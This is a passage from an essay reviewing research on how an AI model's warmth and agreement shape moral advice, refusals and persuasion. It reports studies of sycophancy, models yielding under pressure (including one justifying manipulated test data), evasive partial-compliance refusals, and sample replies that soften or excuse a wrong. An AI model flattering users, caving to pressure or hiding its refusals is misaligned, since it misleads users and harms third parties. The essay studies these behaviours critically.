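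A follow-up, *Just the facts*, tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people. The effect persisted when the AI kept its answers concise, when participants knew it was meant to change their minds, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. It disappeared only when the AI had to persuade people without counterevidence. People who said they felt persuaded mostly credited the AI's evidence and reasoning. Such self-reports are weak support on their own, since people are poor judges of what influenced them, but these match the result of removing the counterevidence.

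Friendliness seems to matter much less here. In Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024), David Rand describes a version of the chatbot that worked just as well without politeness or rapport-building, though he guesses that outright rudeness would make it less effective. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people by Boissin, Costello and Alonso, found that neither a humanlike conversational tone nor participants' belief that the AI was a human expert made a significant difference. Rand's version is the closer test of warmth, because a humanlike tone isn't always a warm one.

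### From factual claims to moral ones

Removing the reasons eliminated the effect on conspiracy beliefs but made no detectable difference to judgments about the trolley problem. This may be because someone who thinks the government staged an attack can learn a fact that counts against that belief, whereas the trolley problem already supplies every relevant fact. It may also be because the conspiracy believers had a view to defend, whereas Krügel and colleagues never asked their participants for an opinion before giving them advice.

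The man whose colleague is taking the blame faces both factual and moral questions. He may wonder whether anyone will find the mistake in the records, or how employers usually treat a late confession. The political and conspiracy experiments suggest that specific evidence on these factual questions would persuade him more than a kind tone would. But he also has to decide whether fairness to his colleague matters more than the risk to his own job. Facts about employers can't settle that, although a long list of them might make the assistant's verdict look better supported than it is.

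On questions of value, a consideration the person had overlooked is the closest thing to new information. Teng and colleagues' chatbot raised such considerations by asking about harm, motives and duties, and it may have persuaded people because the points were good. But neither that study nor the one by Lyu and colleagues included a chatbot that gave only a verdict, so we can't tell whether the considerations were what persuaded people. Krügel and colleagues tested bare verdicts, but only on one famous dilemma whose arguments are easy to guess. Arguments may well matter more in the man's case, where he could easily have missed something.

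### What remains for liking to explain

For factual beliefs, evidence clearly matters more than friendliness, since the effect persisted without rapport but not without evidence. For moral dilemmas, getting a verdict at all seems to have the largest effect when people haven't yet committed to an answer. Relief is a plausible explanation, but it has been tested less thoroughly than the role of information in changing factual beliefs.

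That still doesn't show that liking has a small effect on moral judgments. Oleksa's experiment was too small to rule out that warmth adds about 4 points on a 100-point scale when the advice is 20 points away. Telling a model to use facts added about 2.3 points in the political experiments. The comparison is loose because the issues and conversations were different, but it means nobody can yet rank warmth below information as an influence on moral judgments.

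Liking may also matter earlier, when people choose which assistant to ask. In these experiments, the researchers assigned each person a chatbot. At home, the man can leave a cold assistant and go back to one he likes. If people in his position tend to accept whatever verdict they get, his choice of assistant could largely determine what he does, even if its warmth doesn't make the verdict more persuasive.

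## When a warm tone comes with agreement

People who haven't made up their minds about a dilemma tend to accept whatever verdict they get, so it matters a great deal which verdict an assistant gives. Warmth can affect how an assistant delivers a verdict, as it did when the neutral and warm answers to the man at work both told him to confess. It can also affect which verdict he hears. An assistant trained to be kind might reply:

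> I'm sorry, this sounds like a horrible week. I hope you won't be so hard on yourself. You never asked your manager to blame anyone, and you have your own job to protect. It's completely understandable to let things settle before you decide whether to say anything.

This answer is gentle with the man and leaves his colleague to take the blame. If he was already inclined to keep quiet, reading it may not change his judgment but only make him surer of it, which the weight of advice can't measure. The experiments on warm advisers would have missed this effect too, because the researchers kept the adviser's position the same, or nearly the same, in every tone.

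### Training models to sound warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested whether making a model sound kinder changes what it tells people. They took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies more warmly. The rewrites had more empathy, informal language, validation of the user and words such as "we". The researchers told GPT-4o to keep the meaning and facts exactly the same, and they checked a sample of 50 rewrites against the originals.

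They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from a small version of Meta's Llama to GPT-4o, on the warm replies. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of new examples. Before and after fine-tuning, the researchers asked each model questions with known answers about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The final version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026), reports average increases for four subjects, ranging from 4.9 points on trivia to 8.6 points on medicine. Its abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which are higher than any of these averages, so that range seems to describe particular models or conditions.

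To test for sycophancy, the researchers added a false belief to each question. For example, a user might ask for the capital of France and say he thinks it is London. The warm models then had an error rate 11 percentage points higher than the originals. The gap was about 7 points when the user expressed no belief, so only about 4 of the 11 points reflect a greater tendency to agree, and the rest reflect a general loss of accuracy.

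The gap also varied with the feelings the user expressed. It grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration or deference toward the model. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. People who ask for advice after doing something wrong are often miserable about it, so the result for sadness may be the most relevant to moral advice.

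### Whether warmth caused the errors

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the new examples contain. To test whether warmth caused the warm models' errors, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained some of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). They did this with two models in the preprint and added GPT-4o in the *Nature* version. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. They were lower than the warm models' rates throughout, and the difference was significant in 79% of the comparisons. Training on these conversations therefore did not by itself cause the warm models' higher error rates.

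But the cold replies were also more direct, which may help a model answer factual questions. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, therefore used a different control. They trained three small models on a larger set of conversations from the same source, once with warm replies and once with ChatGPT's original replies. This table shows how many questions about common misconceptions each model then answered correctly:

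| Model | Before training | After training on original replies | After training on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 65% | 65% |
| Qwen3 8B | 82% | 73% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 73% | 70% | 71% |

The warm replies did no more harm here than the ordinary ones. On trivia, they harmed two of the models more and the third less. Shi and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to the mismatch between long, chatty training conversations and short test questions.

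This weakens the case against warmth but doesn't overturn it. All three models were small, and small models may be the most easily damaged by any fine-tuning. In the earlier study, the smallest Llama was the only model to lose general knowledge after warmth training. For larger models, the cold control still suggests that something in the warm style is responsible.

Shi and colleagues' results are also weak evidence on whether warmth increases agreement. Before any training, the three models resisted the user's view in only about 4% to 6% of cases on the sycophancy test, so warmth could hardly make them more sycophantic. Shi and colleagues did find that adding emotional remarks to questions made models slightly less sycophantic, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier result for sadness.

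### From wrong facts to wrong verdicts

These tests were mainly factual, so they do not show that a warm model gives worse moral advice. They do give some reason to expect it, because moral verdicts often depend on facts. If a model wrongly tells the man that his colleague will face no consequences, its verdict on whether he should stay silent will probably be wrong too.

Another reason is that agreeing with someone's excuse is harder to catch than agreeing with a false fact. A model that agrees that London is the capital of France, which anyone can check, seems unlikely to be firmer when a user claims that silence does no harm. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* also mentions early evidence that warm models affirm users more often in personal-advice cases where they shouldn't. This is only a brief supplementary result, however. The warm models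 also refused openly harmful requests about as often as the originals did, so warmth training may make a model more lenient about ordinary lapses like the man's without weakening its firm prohibitions.

Even a small loss of reliability could cancel the benefit of a more persuasive tone. In the invented figures used earlier, people accept 60% of well-supported advice and 30% of poorly supported advice from a neutral assistant, and 70% and 50% from a warm one. The last row below shows the result if warmth training changes 7% of the assistant's answers from well supported to poorly supported, about the size of the drop on factual questions.

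| Assistant | Advice that is well supported | Good advice accepted, per 100 answers | Bad advice accepted, per 100 answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 48 | 6 | 42 |
| Warm, equally reliable | 80% | 56 | 10 | 46 |
| Warm, less reliable | 73% | 51.1 | 13.5 | 37.6 |

If accepting bad advice does as much harm as accepting good advice does good, the warm assistant is better than the neutral one only when it is nearly as reliable. With these figures, a drop in reliability of more than about 3 points makes it worse.

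### What agreement does to moral judgments

An AI's agreement affects how people judge their own conduct, whatever makes the AI agreeable. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first gave 11 language models thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of questionable acts. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned 49% more often than people did.

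The 49% figure seems to be a gap in percentage points, not a relative increase. One of the sets consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human approval rate was zero and a relative increase over it can't be calculated. The models approved of the poster's behavior in 51% of these posts.

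Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments, meaning that they had recorded their plans in advance, with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a conflict adapted from Reddit. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were after agreement than after criticism, on a seven-point scale:

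| Experiment | People | Conviction of being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, adviser described as AI or human | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. They apologized or admitted fault in 75% of the messages after criticism and in 50% after agreement. This may be partly because the agreeing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. The man's excuse is easiest to accept if the assistant says nothing about his colleague.

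People liked the agreeable AI's advice, which made them less willing to apologize. Participants in the first and third experiments rated this AI 6% to 9% higher for moral integrity and were about 13% more willing to use it again. If developers train models on users' ratings, this preference could make the models more sycophantic.

The experiments compared agreement with criticism, so the differences in results combine the effect of being told you were right with the effect of being told you were wrong. We can't tell from them how far an agreeable AI moves people from what they would have thought without advice. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because people often took one as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a design that includes a neutral chatbot and gives every version the same instructions about tone,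 so that only agreement varies.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports a more reassuring result from 1,500 people making 30 kinds of decision, some of them moral. On average, AI advice moved people away from their initial leanings, although most of the experts surveyed had predicted otherwise. More sycophantic advice had less of this effect. Participants did not prefer greater sycophancy, contrary to what Cheng and colleagues found.

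Both results can be true. Cheng and colleagues drew their imagined conflicts from cases in which people had condemned the user's conduct and GPT-4o had endorsed it. Their result shows what happens when an AI sides with someone who is in the wrong, while the other experiment better indicates the average effect of asking an AI for advice.

### Whether tone or agreement has the effect

Cheng and colleagues' first experiment also varied the tone of the reply. Some participants read warm, humanlike replies, and others read neutral, machinelike ones. Whether the reply agreed with participants affected how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends. Tone had no significant effect on either, and it did not significantly change the effect of agreement.

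Tone may still have a small effect. The estimate for agreement had a margin of about 0.3 points either way, and if the estimate for tone was about as precise, the experiment could have missed an effect of that size. This is about 5% of the scale, close to the 4 points out of 100 that Oleksa's experiment couldn't rule out. The warm style was also more humanlike, so the effects of warmth and humanlikeness could have offset each other.

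Tone did affect moral trust, meaning belief in the AI's integrity. Agreement raised this trust less when the reply was warm than when it was neutral, possibly because people recognize flattery more easily when the tone is warm.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, found a similar pattern when 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot. It either praised them or kept to a neutral manner, and it either adopted their opinion or continued to present both sides. These are the average ratings of how authentic it seemed, on a seven-point scale:

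| Manner | Adopted the user's opinion | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Adopting the user's opinion made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and the neutral one more authentic (interaction p = .033). One participant compared the complimentary, agreeing version to a "yes man". Another, who had talked to the neutral version, thought it agreed with him because he was making good points.

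The interaction was small, explaining about 2% of the variation in authenticity, and it was linked to trust only through authenticity. The chatbots may also have differed too little in manner to test the interaction well, since participants rated the complimentary one only 0.16 points more complimentary than the neutral one. The paper reports this difference as significant (p = .012), but its standard errors suggest that the difference could easily be due to chance.

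The conversations did not change people's opinions of self-driving cars overall. But 73% of people who talked to the neutral, agreeing chatbot kept or strengthened their original view, compared with 57% for the neutral chatbot that presented both sides. Sun and Wang treat this result as exploratory. If it holds up, the most effective excuse for the man might be a dry one, such as "you have no duty to volunteer information that nobody has requested". It sounds impartial, so someone who watches for gushing praise would miss the flattery.

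People lose trust in an agreeable AI when they can see that it is wrong. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), an experiment with 100 people, those whose chatbot agreed with factual errors relied on it only 58% of the time and said afterwards that they trusted it less. Flattery is much harder to detect in a moral judgment than in a factual answer.

### Staying warm while disagreeing

A friend can kindly tell someone that he was wrong, so warmth does not require agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn to link the two from people, who often soften the truth to protect a relationship. The people who rate answers during training may also reward warmth over correctness. According to Sun and Wang, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that was "overly flattering or agreeable" and acknowledged optimizing for users' short-term satisfaction.

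If warmth and agreement are connected because of the training examples, different examples might separate them. The warm replies in Ibrahim and colleagues' study included more validation of the user, which is already close to agreement. The researchers propose training models on warm but honest disagreement instead, such as skilled therapists' responses. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) try a similar approach to make warm models safer, pairing disagreeable users with warm, calming replies.

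Shi and colleagues trained models to use a warm tone for emotional support and a firm one for questions that invite sycophancy. With this training, Llama resisted the user's view in 9.6% of cases, up from 3.7%, but it still gave way about nine times out of ten.

The best evidence that current models can be both warm and firm comes from Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026). In *FIGS*, they tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. An AI playing a user pressured each model over five messages. In one conversation, the user was anxious about a performance review and wanted the model to justify manipulating test data. A second AI judged whether the model gave in and, separately, whether it acknowledged the user's feelings and circumstances.

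With ordinary instructions, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the conversations designed to test for it. The least sycophantic, Grok 4.6, was also the coldest. An instruction to prioritize accuracy made every model less sycophantic, but most of them also became worse at responding to the user's feelings. The researchers then wrote a prompt that asked for firmness and proportionate warmth together, and tried it on four models. The results for two of them were:

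| Model and type of failure | Ordinary prompt | Accuracy prompt | Warm and firm prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophancy | 64.4% | 7.4% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, poor response to feelings | 5.5% | 41.8% | under 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, sycophancy | 27.4% | 3.1% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, poor response to feelings | 0.9% | 15.5% | under 2% |

The warm and firm prompt cut sycophancy by about half or more in all four models without making them colder, so models can become much less agreeable and stay warm. The accuracy prompt reduced sycophancy more than the warm and firm prompt did.

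Pulipaka and colleagues adjusted the warm and firm prompt by hand to do well on their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. The failure rates probably also overstate how often these models give in during ordinary conversations, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, when a DeepSeek model failed only one, kept that one. The users were simulated, so the results can't show whether a real person would accept criticism from a warm and firm assistant.

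The benchmark suggests that an assistant's first answer is a poor guide to its final judgment. In the ordinary conversations, 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the first reply. The assistant might first tell the man that he should confess, then agree with him a few messages later, after he says that he can't afford to lose his job and that his colleague will get over it.

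## Refusals and moral criticism in a warm or cold tone

An assistant that stays firm still has to get the man at work to listen. Telling him to confess implies that he is wronging his colleague, and people often respond defensively to such criticism. A warm tone might make them less defensive. Research on human speakers gives this some support, but the main studies of how AI systems refuse requests measured only how users rated the refusals.

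### Why people resist moral criticism

Some of the resistance comes from feeling pressured rather than from moral disagreement. In *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966), the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who feel their freedom to decide is threatened will try to reassert it, for example by doing the opposite of what the speaker wants. Dillard and Shen (2005), in *On the Nature of Reactance and Its Role in Persuasive Health Communication*, studied messages about flossing and binge drinking and concluded that reactance is a mixture of anger and arguing back. Forceful wording can provoke it, so "you have to tell your manager" is more likely to meet resistance than "I think you should tell your manager".

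Moral criticism also threatens people's view of themselves as decent. Monin, Sawyer and Marquez (2008), in *The Rejection of Moral Rebels*, had some participants do a task with racist implications while others watched. Those who had done the task disliked someone who refused to do it on principle, but the observers did not. In another experiment, participants who had first described a trait or value important to them did not show this dislike. Thinking about it may have made them feel secure enough not to need to defend themselves.

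People can resent someone they expect to judge them, even if that person hasn't criticized them. For *Do-Gooder Derogation* (2012), Minson and Monin asked meat eaters to write down the words that came to mind about vegetarians, and 47% wrote at least one negative word. The more they expected vegetarians to feel morally superior, the more negative words they wrote. In a second study, participants rated vegetarians less favorably if they had first thought about how vegetarians would judge them.

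A warm, non-judgmental manner could weaken all these reactions. If the assistant leaves the decision to the man, it threatens his freedom less. If it treats him as a frightened person who made a mistake, he can admit the mistake without concluding he is a bad person. He would also have less reason to think the assistant looks down on him.

A warm tone doesn't have to make people agree with a refusal or moral criticism. It might only lead them to read the reasons instead of looking for a way to dismiss them. If they could still reject poor reasons, warmth would improve their discernment.

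In the warm answer at the start of the running example, the AI told the man, "you clearly care about doing the right thing". This resembles the exercise that kept participants from disliking the moral rebel, but they described their own values. The man would be getting a compliment from the AI that is criticizing him, and he might see it as a tactic.

### What deep canvassing adds to arguments

The best evidence on non-judgmental persuasion between people comes from deep canvassing, in which campaigners talk to voters at their doors, ask about their experiences and listen without criticizing them. *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) studied conversations between 56 canvassers and 501 voters in the Miami area. Some voters talked about transgender people for about ten minutes, and the canvasser asked them to recall a time when others had judged them for being different.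 The rest talked about recycling.

Voters who had the first kind of conversation became more positive about transgender people, and the difference lasted at least three months. The difference was larger than the average fall in Americans' prejudice against gay people between 1998 and 2012.

That experiment could not show which part of the conversation had worked, so Kalla and Broockman (2020) separated the parts in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation*. In an experiment about unauthorized immigrants, some canvassers only gave arguments. Others gave the same arguments and also exchanged personal stories with voters without judging what they said.

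Arguments alone had no detectable effect. Adding an exchange of stories reduced hostile attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, and the effect lasted at least four months. In two further experiments, on attitudes to transgender people, the effects were 0.08 and 0.04. In all, 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters in seven places.

These effects are small. If the standard deviation were 25 points on a 100-point scale, an effect of 0.08 would be a shift of 2 points. But prejudice is hard to change, and the shift lasted for months after a single conversation with a stranger.

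The exchange also included stories, listening and a longer conversation, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of a non-judgmental manner. In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (2023), Kalla and Broockman report evidence that hearing about the experiences of someone from the other group is an effective part of these exchanges. A non-judgmental manner may matter mainly because it keeps people at the door long enough to hear the story.

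The equivalent for the man at work would be hearing what this week has been like for his colleague. An assistant can describe that in a warm or plain tone.

Deep canvassing has not worked as well for AI. In the political experiments described earlier, it did worse than a simple instruction to persuade, perhaps because patience means more from a human canvasser. The voter knows that the canvasser disagrees and could have been scornful, whereas people may expect patience from a chatbot.

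Another possibility is that the chatbots with other instructions were already polite, so a special effort to avoid judging people added little. Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* discusses an election experiment in which chatbots used politeness and evidence more than any other tactics. Stafford points out that this is less surprising than it seems, because the researchers had told the models to make a respectful case based on arguments. We therefore cannot infer how much politeness contributed from how often the chatbots used it.

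### Whether people are as defensive with a machine

A chatbot may provoke less resistance than a human critic. It has no career to protect and has never had to own up to a manager, so the man can't compare its conduct with his own as meat eaters compare themselves with vegetarians.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to another person and others to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against the participant's position. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

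The reason seems to be that people see little point in trying to convince a machine. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade, and many said that it could not really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed. This reluctance to argue is useful when the assistant is right. But people find the weak points in a case by arguing back, so they may be accepting more of the AI's judgments because they check them less.

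If people already resist an AI less, a warm tone has less resistance to remove, which could help explain why the experiments on warm advisers found so little. However, a question about the best time to exercise doesn't threaten how people see themselves. An AI that won't change its position can also provoke people, as the chatbot in the Leiden pilot seemed to do.

People may also care less about an AI's disapproval than about a person's. *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt* (2022) reports three studies in which people imagined noticing a billing error at a shop checkout. They were less inclined to report the error to an AI agent than to a human one, and lower guilt helped to explain the difference. The AI in these studies represented the shop and had not criticized anyone. But if people also feel less guilty when an AI objects to their conduct, its criticism would hurt less and might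 do less to change their behavior.

*Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* found that how people received an AI's moral verdicts depended partly on whether the verdicts fitted their existing beliefs. People with positive attitudes to AI trusted the verdicts more and thought them fairer, but were only sometimes more willing to act on them. A user's attitude to AI could therefore affect how they rate a chatbot's criticism much more than whether they act on it.

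### Moral appeals from an AI

Some studies suggest that people particularly dislike moral arguments from a machine. *Economic vs. Moral* (2025) reports two studies of financial advice on short trades (bets that a price will fall), which some people consider wrong. Moral arguments for the trade persuaded people when they came from a human adviser, and economic arguments persuaded them when they came from an algorithm. On this evidence, the man might listen to an assistant's explanation of how his company will treat a late confession but not to its opinion about fairness.

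Human-like cues may also put donors off when a chatbot asks for money. In an article from George Mason University (2025), the researcher Bhattacharya guesses that this is because giving depends on empathy, so cues that suit a chatbot in a shop may seem creepy when it asks for charity.

But a much larger set of experiments found that an AI can be very good at making a moral appeal. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the last experiment, AI was nearly three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real donations to Save the Children.

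The researchers attribute the AI's advantage mainly to its ability to provide a lot of information quickly. When they restricted it to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. The donations are evidence against the idea that moral appeals from a machine generally fail, but they don't show that people responded to the AI's kindness.

*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) also found no meaningful difference between the influence of AI and human advice on moral dilemmas across four studies. This fits what Krügel and colleagues found with the trolley problem.

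These results may differ because people were asked to do different things. Someone who gives to Save the Children gets to feel generous, and someone judging a trolley problem has done nothing wrong. The man has to accept that he has behaved badly, so defensiveness should matter most in his case.

The closest test of tone in this situation is still Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, in which a warm or neutral style made no significant difference to people's willingness to make amends. But the participants only imagined having done wrong. If their self-image wasn't threatened, they had little defensiveness for a warm tone to reduce. Varying the tone in the researchers' experiment on people's real conflicts would have been a better test.

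### How users rate refusals

A refusal can also be a moral criticism. An assistant that won't help someone read a partner's messages implies that the person shouldn't read them. Researchers have studied refusals more than other kinds of AI criticism, partly because developers want models to refuse harmful requests without driving users away.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people in the US to judge eight chatbot responses each, for a total of 3,840. Participants played a role with either an innocent or a malicious motive. For example, someone asking how companies prevent network intrusions might be an IT specialist or a hacker. Half of the responses answered the question fully, and the rest used one of four styles of refusal:

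| Style | What the chatbot did | How people rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declined without elaborating | Worst |
| Explanation | Declined and gave a reason | Better, especially for transparency |
| Redirection | Declined and offered safer, related information | Slightly worse than explanation |
| Partial compliance | Gave general information without details anyone could act on | Best of the four |

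People liked a full answer most, whatever motive they were assigned. Compared with a full answer, partial compliance lowered positive ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a direct refusal did.

Giving a general answer may succeed partly because users get something. Many of the questions seemed harmless, including "How do vaccines work?", and a general answer to them is close to what an ordinary user wants. An outright refusal would seem absurd to users without a bad motive, and giving a moral reason for it would imply that they had one.

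Another reason is that partial compliance hides the refusal. Zheng and colleagues define it as a response that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete". The chatbot never tells users that it is declining anything, so they have no criticism to resent and no moral reason to consider. If the man asked for help shifting the blame, a chatbot using this style would give him general tips on writing to a manager about mistakes. He might be satisfied and never learn that the chatbot objected.

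A developer who trained a model to maximize these ratings could therefore end up with one that avoids conflict by being evasive. Current training does not seem to push in that direction. The nine language models the researchers tested used partial compliance less often than other kinds of refusal, and many of the automated systems that score answers during training also ranked it low.

People playing a malicious role rated refusals worse than people playing an innocent one did, after Zheng and colleagues accounted for whether the chatbot was refusing the right requests. This could be defensiveness, since the malicious users had something to be ashamed of. But they were acting, and the researchers could not confirm that participants stayed in their roles.

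### Ethical and technical refusals

Outside the laboratory, users seem to dislike ethical refusals more than other kinds. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a request, read answers from two models and choose the better one or declare a tie. He trained a classifier to sort the answers into five types. This table shows how often each type won:

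| Type of answer | Wins overall | Wins against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | – |
| Raised an ethical concern but helped | 38% | 27% |
| Mentioned a limitation but helped | 30% | 25% |
| Refused because of a limitation | 16% | 13% |
| Refused for ethical reasons | 8% | 4% |

Pasch suggests that an ethical refusal can seem patronizing because it implies a judgment of the user's motives. A refusal based on a technical limit, such as being unable to look up today's gold price, doesn't imply such a judgment.

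However, technical refusals may also win more often partly because the alternatives are worse. A model that gives today's gold price without access to current data may have made it up, so a user might sensibly prefer the refusal. When one model refuses to tell an edgy joke and the other tells it, the second has given the user what he asked for.

The second row also suggests that users mind ethical comments less than not getting an answer. In one example, a model's answer included a disclaimer about not encouraging gambling, followed by the betting formulas the user wanted. With other features of the answers held constant, raising an ethical concern while helping reduced the chance of winning by about 7 percentage points, compared with about 10 points for mentioning a technical limitation. An ethical refusal reduced it by about 37 points.

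This is encouraging for cases where an assistant can offer moral criticism and help together. The assistant could tell the man that he should confess and still help him work out what to say. It is less useful when helping would itself cause the harm.

Ethical refusals also won more often when they were longer, by about 9 percentage points per standard deviation of length, and slightly more often when they were more closely related to the request. Longer refusals probably gave more reasons, but they may also have offered more alternatives, and Pasch did not measure their tone. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time when a moderation tool had flagged the request as harmful, compared with 7% otherwise. Perhaps users could see the justification, or perhaps some had entered a harmful request to check that the model would refuse it.

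Neither study shows whether a refusal changed anyone's moral judgment. A user may prefer the model that answered and still decide that the one that refused had a valid objection, or may rate a polite refusal highly and then put the same request to another chatbot. Zheng and colleagues asked whether the chatbot should have complied, which comes close to asking whether the user accepted its verdict. But they asked only after the response, so the answers can't show whether anyone had changed their mind.

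To find out whether a refusal's tone changes people's moral judgments, researchers would need to ask people how wrong an act is, have a chatbot refuse to help with it in different tones, and then ask again. They could also record whether people tried to get the same help elsewhere. Neither study varied warmth separately from what the refusal said, so even their results on satisfaction reflect the refusal strategy more than its tone.

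### Matching the tone to the wrong

Research on robots suggests that no single tone suits every refusal. *Tact in Noncompliance* (Jackson, Wen and Williams, 2019) studied robots that reject unethical commands. It used the idea of face threat, or how much a remark damages the listener's public image. "Are you sure about that?" threatens face slightly, while "That is wrong, and you shouldn't have asked" threatens it a great deal.

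They argue that face threat should be proportional to how serious the wrong is. In their experiment, mismatched refusals made the robot seem too harsh, too direct or too polite, and could make people like it less. So a warm refusal can seem inappropriate too. For example, a robot that responds sweetly to a cruel command may seem not to have understood it.

These findings concern how people judge the robot, but a greater concern is that a mild response may change how they judge the act. In *Language-Capable Robots May Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (2019), Jackson and Williams found that a robot that responds to an unethical command by asking for clarification can make people see the relevant moral norm as weaker. In an invented example, a robot told to break someone's vase asks which vase. The question is polite, but it implies that the robot would break a vase if it knew which one.

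This experiment shows that people can take a robot's response as information about what is acceptable. The response was a question about which vase to break, not a refusal, so the experiment doesn't show that gentle refusals have the same effect. If people also take tone as information about what is acceptable, someone who gets a cheerful "no" may conclude that his request was slightly awkward rather than wrong.

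Research on science communication raises a similar concern. The University of Florida's *How Chatbots Can Effectively Communicate Science Information* describes experiments with fearful and hopeful appeals about sunscreen and biodiversity. The researchers suggest that a friendly chatbot may lower people's sense of risk, making hopeful appeals seem more lighthearted and "less compelling." A friendly manner could also make moral danger seem less serious, though moral danger isn't the same as the danger of sunburn.

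*Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot* (Zhu, Williams and colleagues, 2020) goes further. Drawing on Confucian ethics, it argues that a robot should sometimes rebuke people even if this is impolite, because an honest rebuke can help someone become better. The argument needs evidence that people improve after a rebuke. The studies of reactance and moral rebels suggest that many might become angry with the robot instead.

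### One refusal in four tones

Much of this conflict comes from treating warmth toward a person and softness about what he did as the same thing. Suppose the man asks the assistant to write an email telling his manager that his colleague made the mistake. A curt refusal might read:

> I won't write this email. It blames your colleague for your mistake, and she could lose her job over it.

This reply is clear, quick to read, and impossible to mistake for flattery. It criticizes the email without commenting on the man's character. But it offers him no alternative, and a frightened person might close the chat and write the email himself.

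A stern version adds blame:

> I won't write this email. It blames your colleague for your mistake, and she could lose her job over it. That is cowardly, and you should be ashamed of asking.

The insulting version makes clear that the wrong was not minor, but it adds no reason that the curt version lacked. If the man already feels guilty, the insult may match what he thinks of himself. More likely, he will defend himself against the charge of cowardice instead of thinking about his colleague.

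The assistant could instead be warm toward him while staying just as clear about the email:

> I won't write this email. It blames your colleague for your mistake, and she could lose her job over it. I know you're frightened, and making a mistake doesn't make you a bad person. If you want to tell your manager what happened, I'll help you find the words.

He can accept the criticism and still think of himself as decent, and he has something else to do. But this version is longer, and its reassurance comes straight after the most important sentence and may be what he remembers. Its offer of help could also make him more likely to confess regardless of the tone, so an experimenter isolating the effect of warmth would have to add the same offer to the other versions.

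The last version is soft about the wrong itself:

> I'm so sorry you're going through this! I'm not sure I'm comfortable with this email, because it might feel a little unfair to your colleague. It's understandable that you want to protect yourself, though. Shall we try a gentler wording?

This reply may be the most pleasant to receive, and it gives the man little reason to feel accused. But "a tiny bit unfair" falsely describes letting someone else take the blame, and the reply no longer mentions that she could lose her job. The assistant has also stopped refusing, since a more gently worded email would still blame her. If he then felt better about sending it, his high opinion of the assistant would be a poor measure of whether its moral advice had worked.

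## Humor in moral messages

A joke can make a wrong seem smaller than it is. It can also relax a frightened person enough to take in advice to confess. The effect may depend heavily on the kind of joke, so it would be a mistake to treat humor as just a stronger form of warmth.

### Kind, self-mocking and cutting jokes

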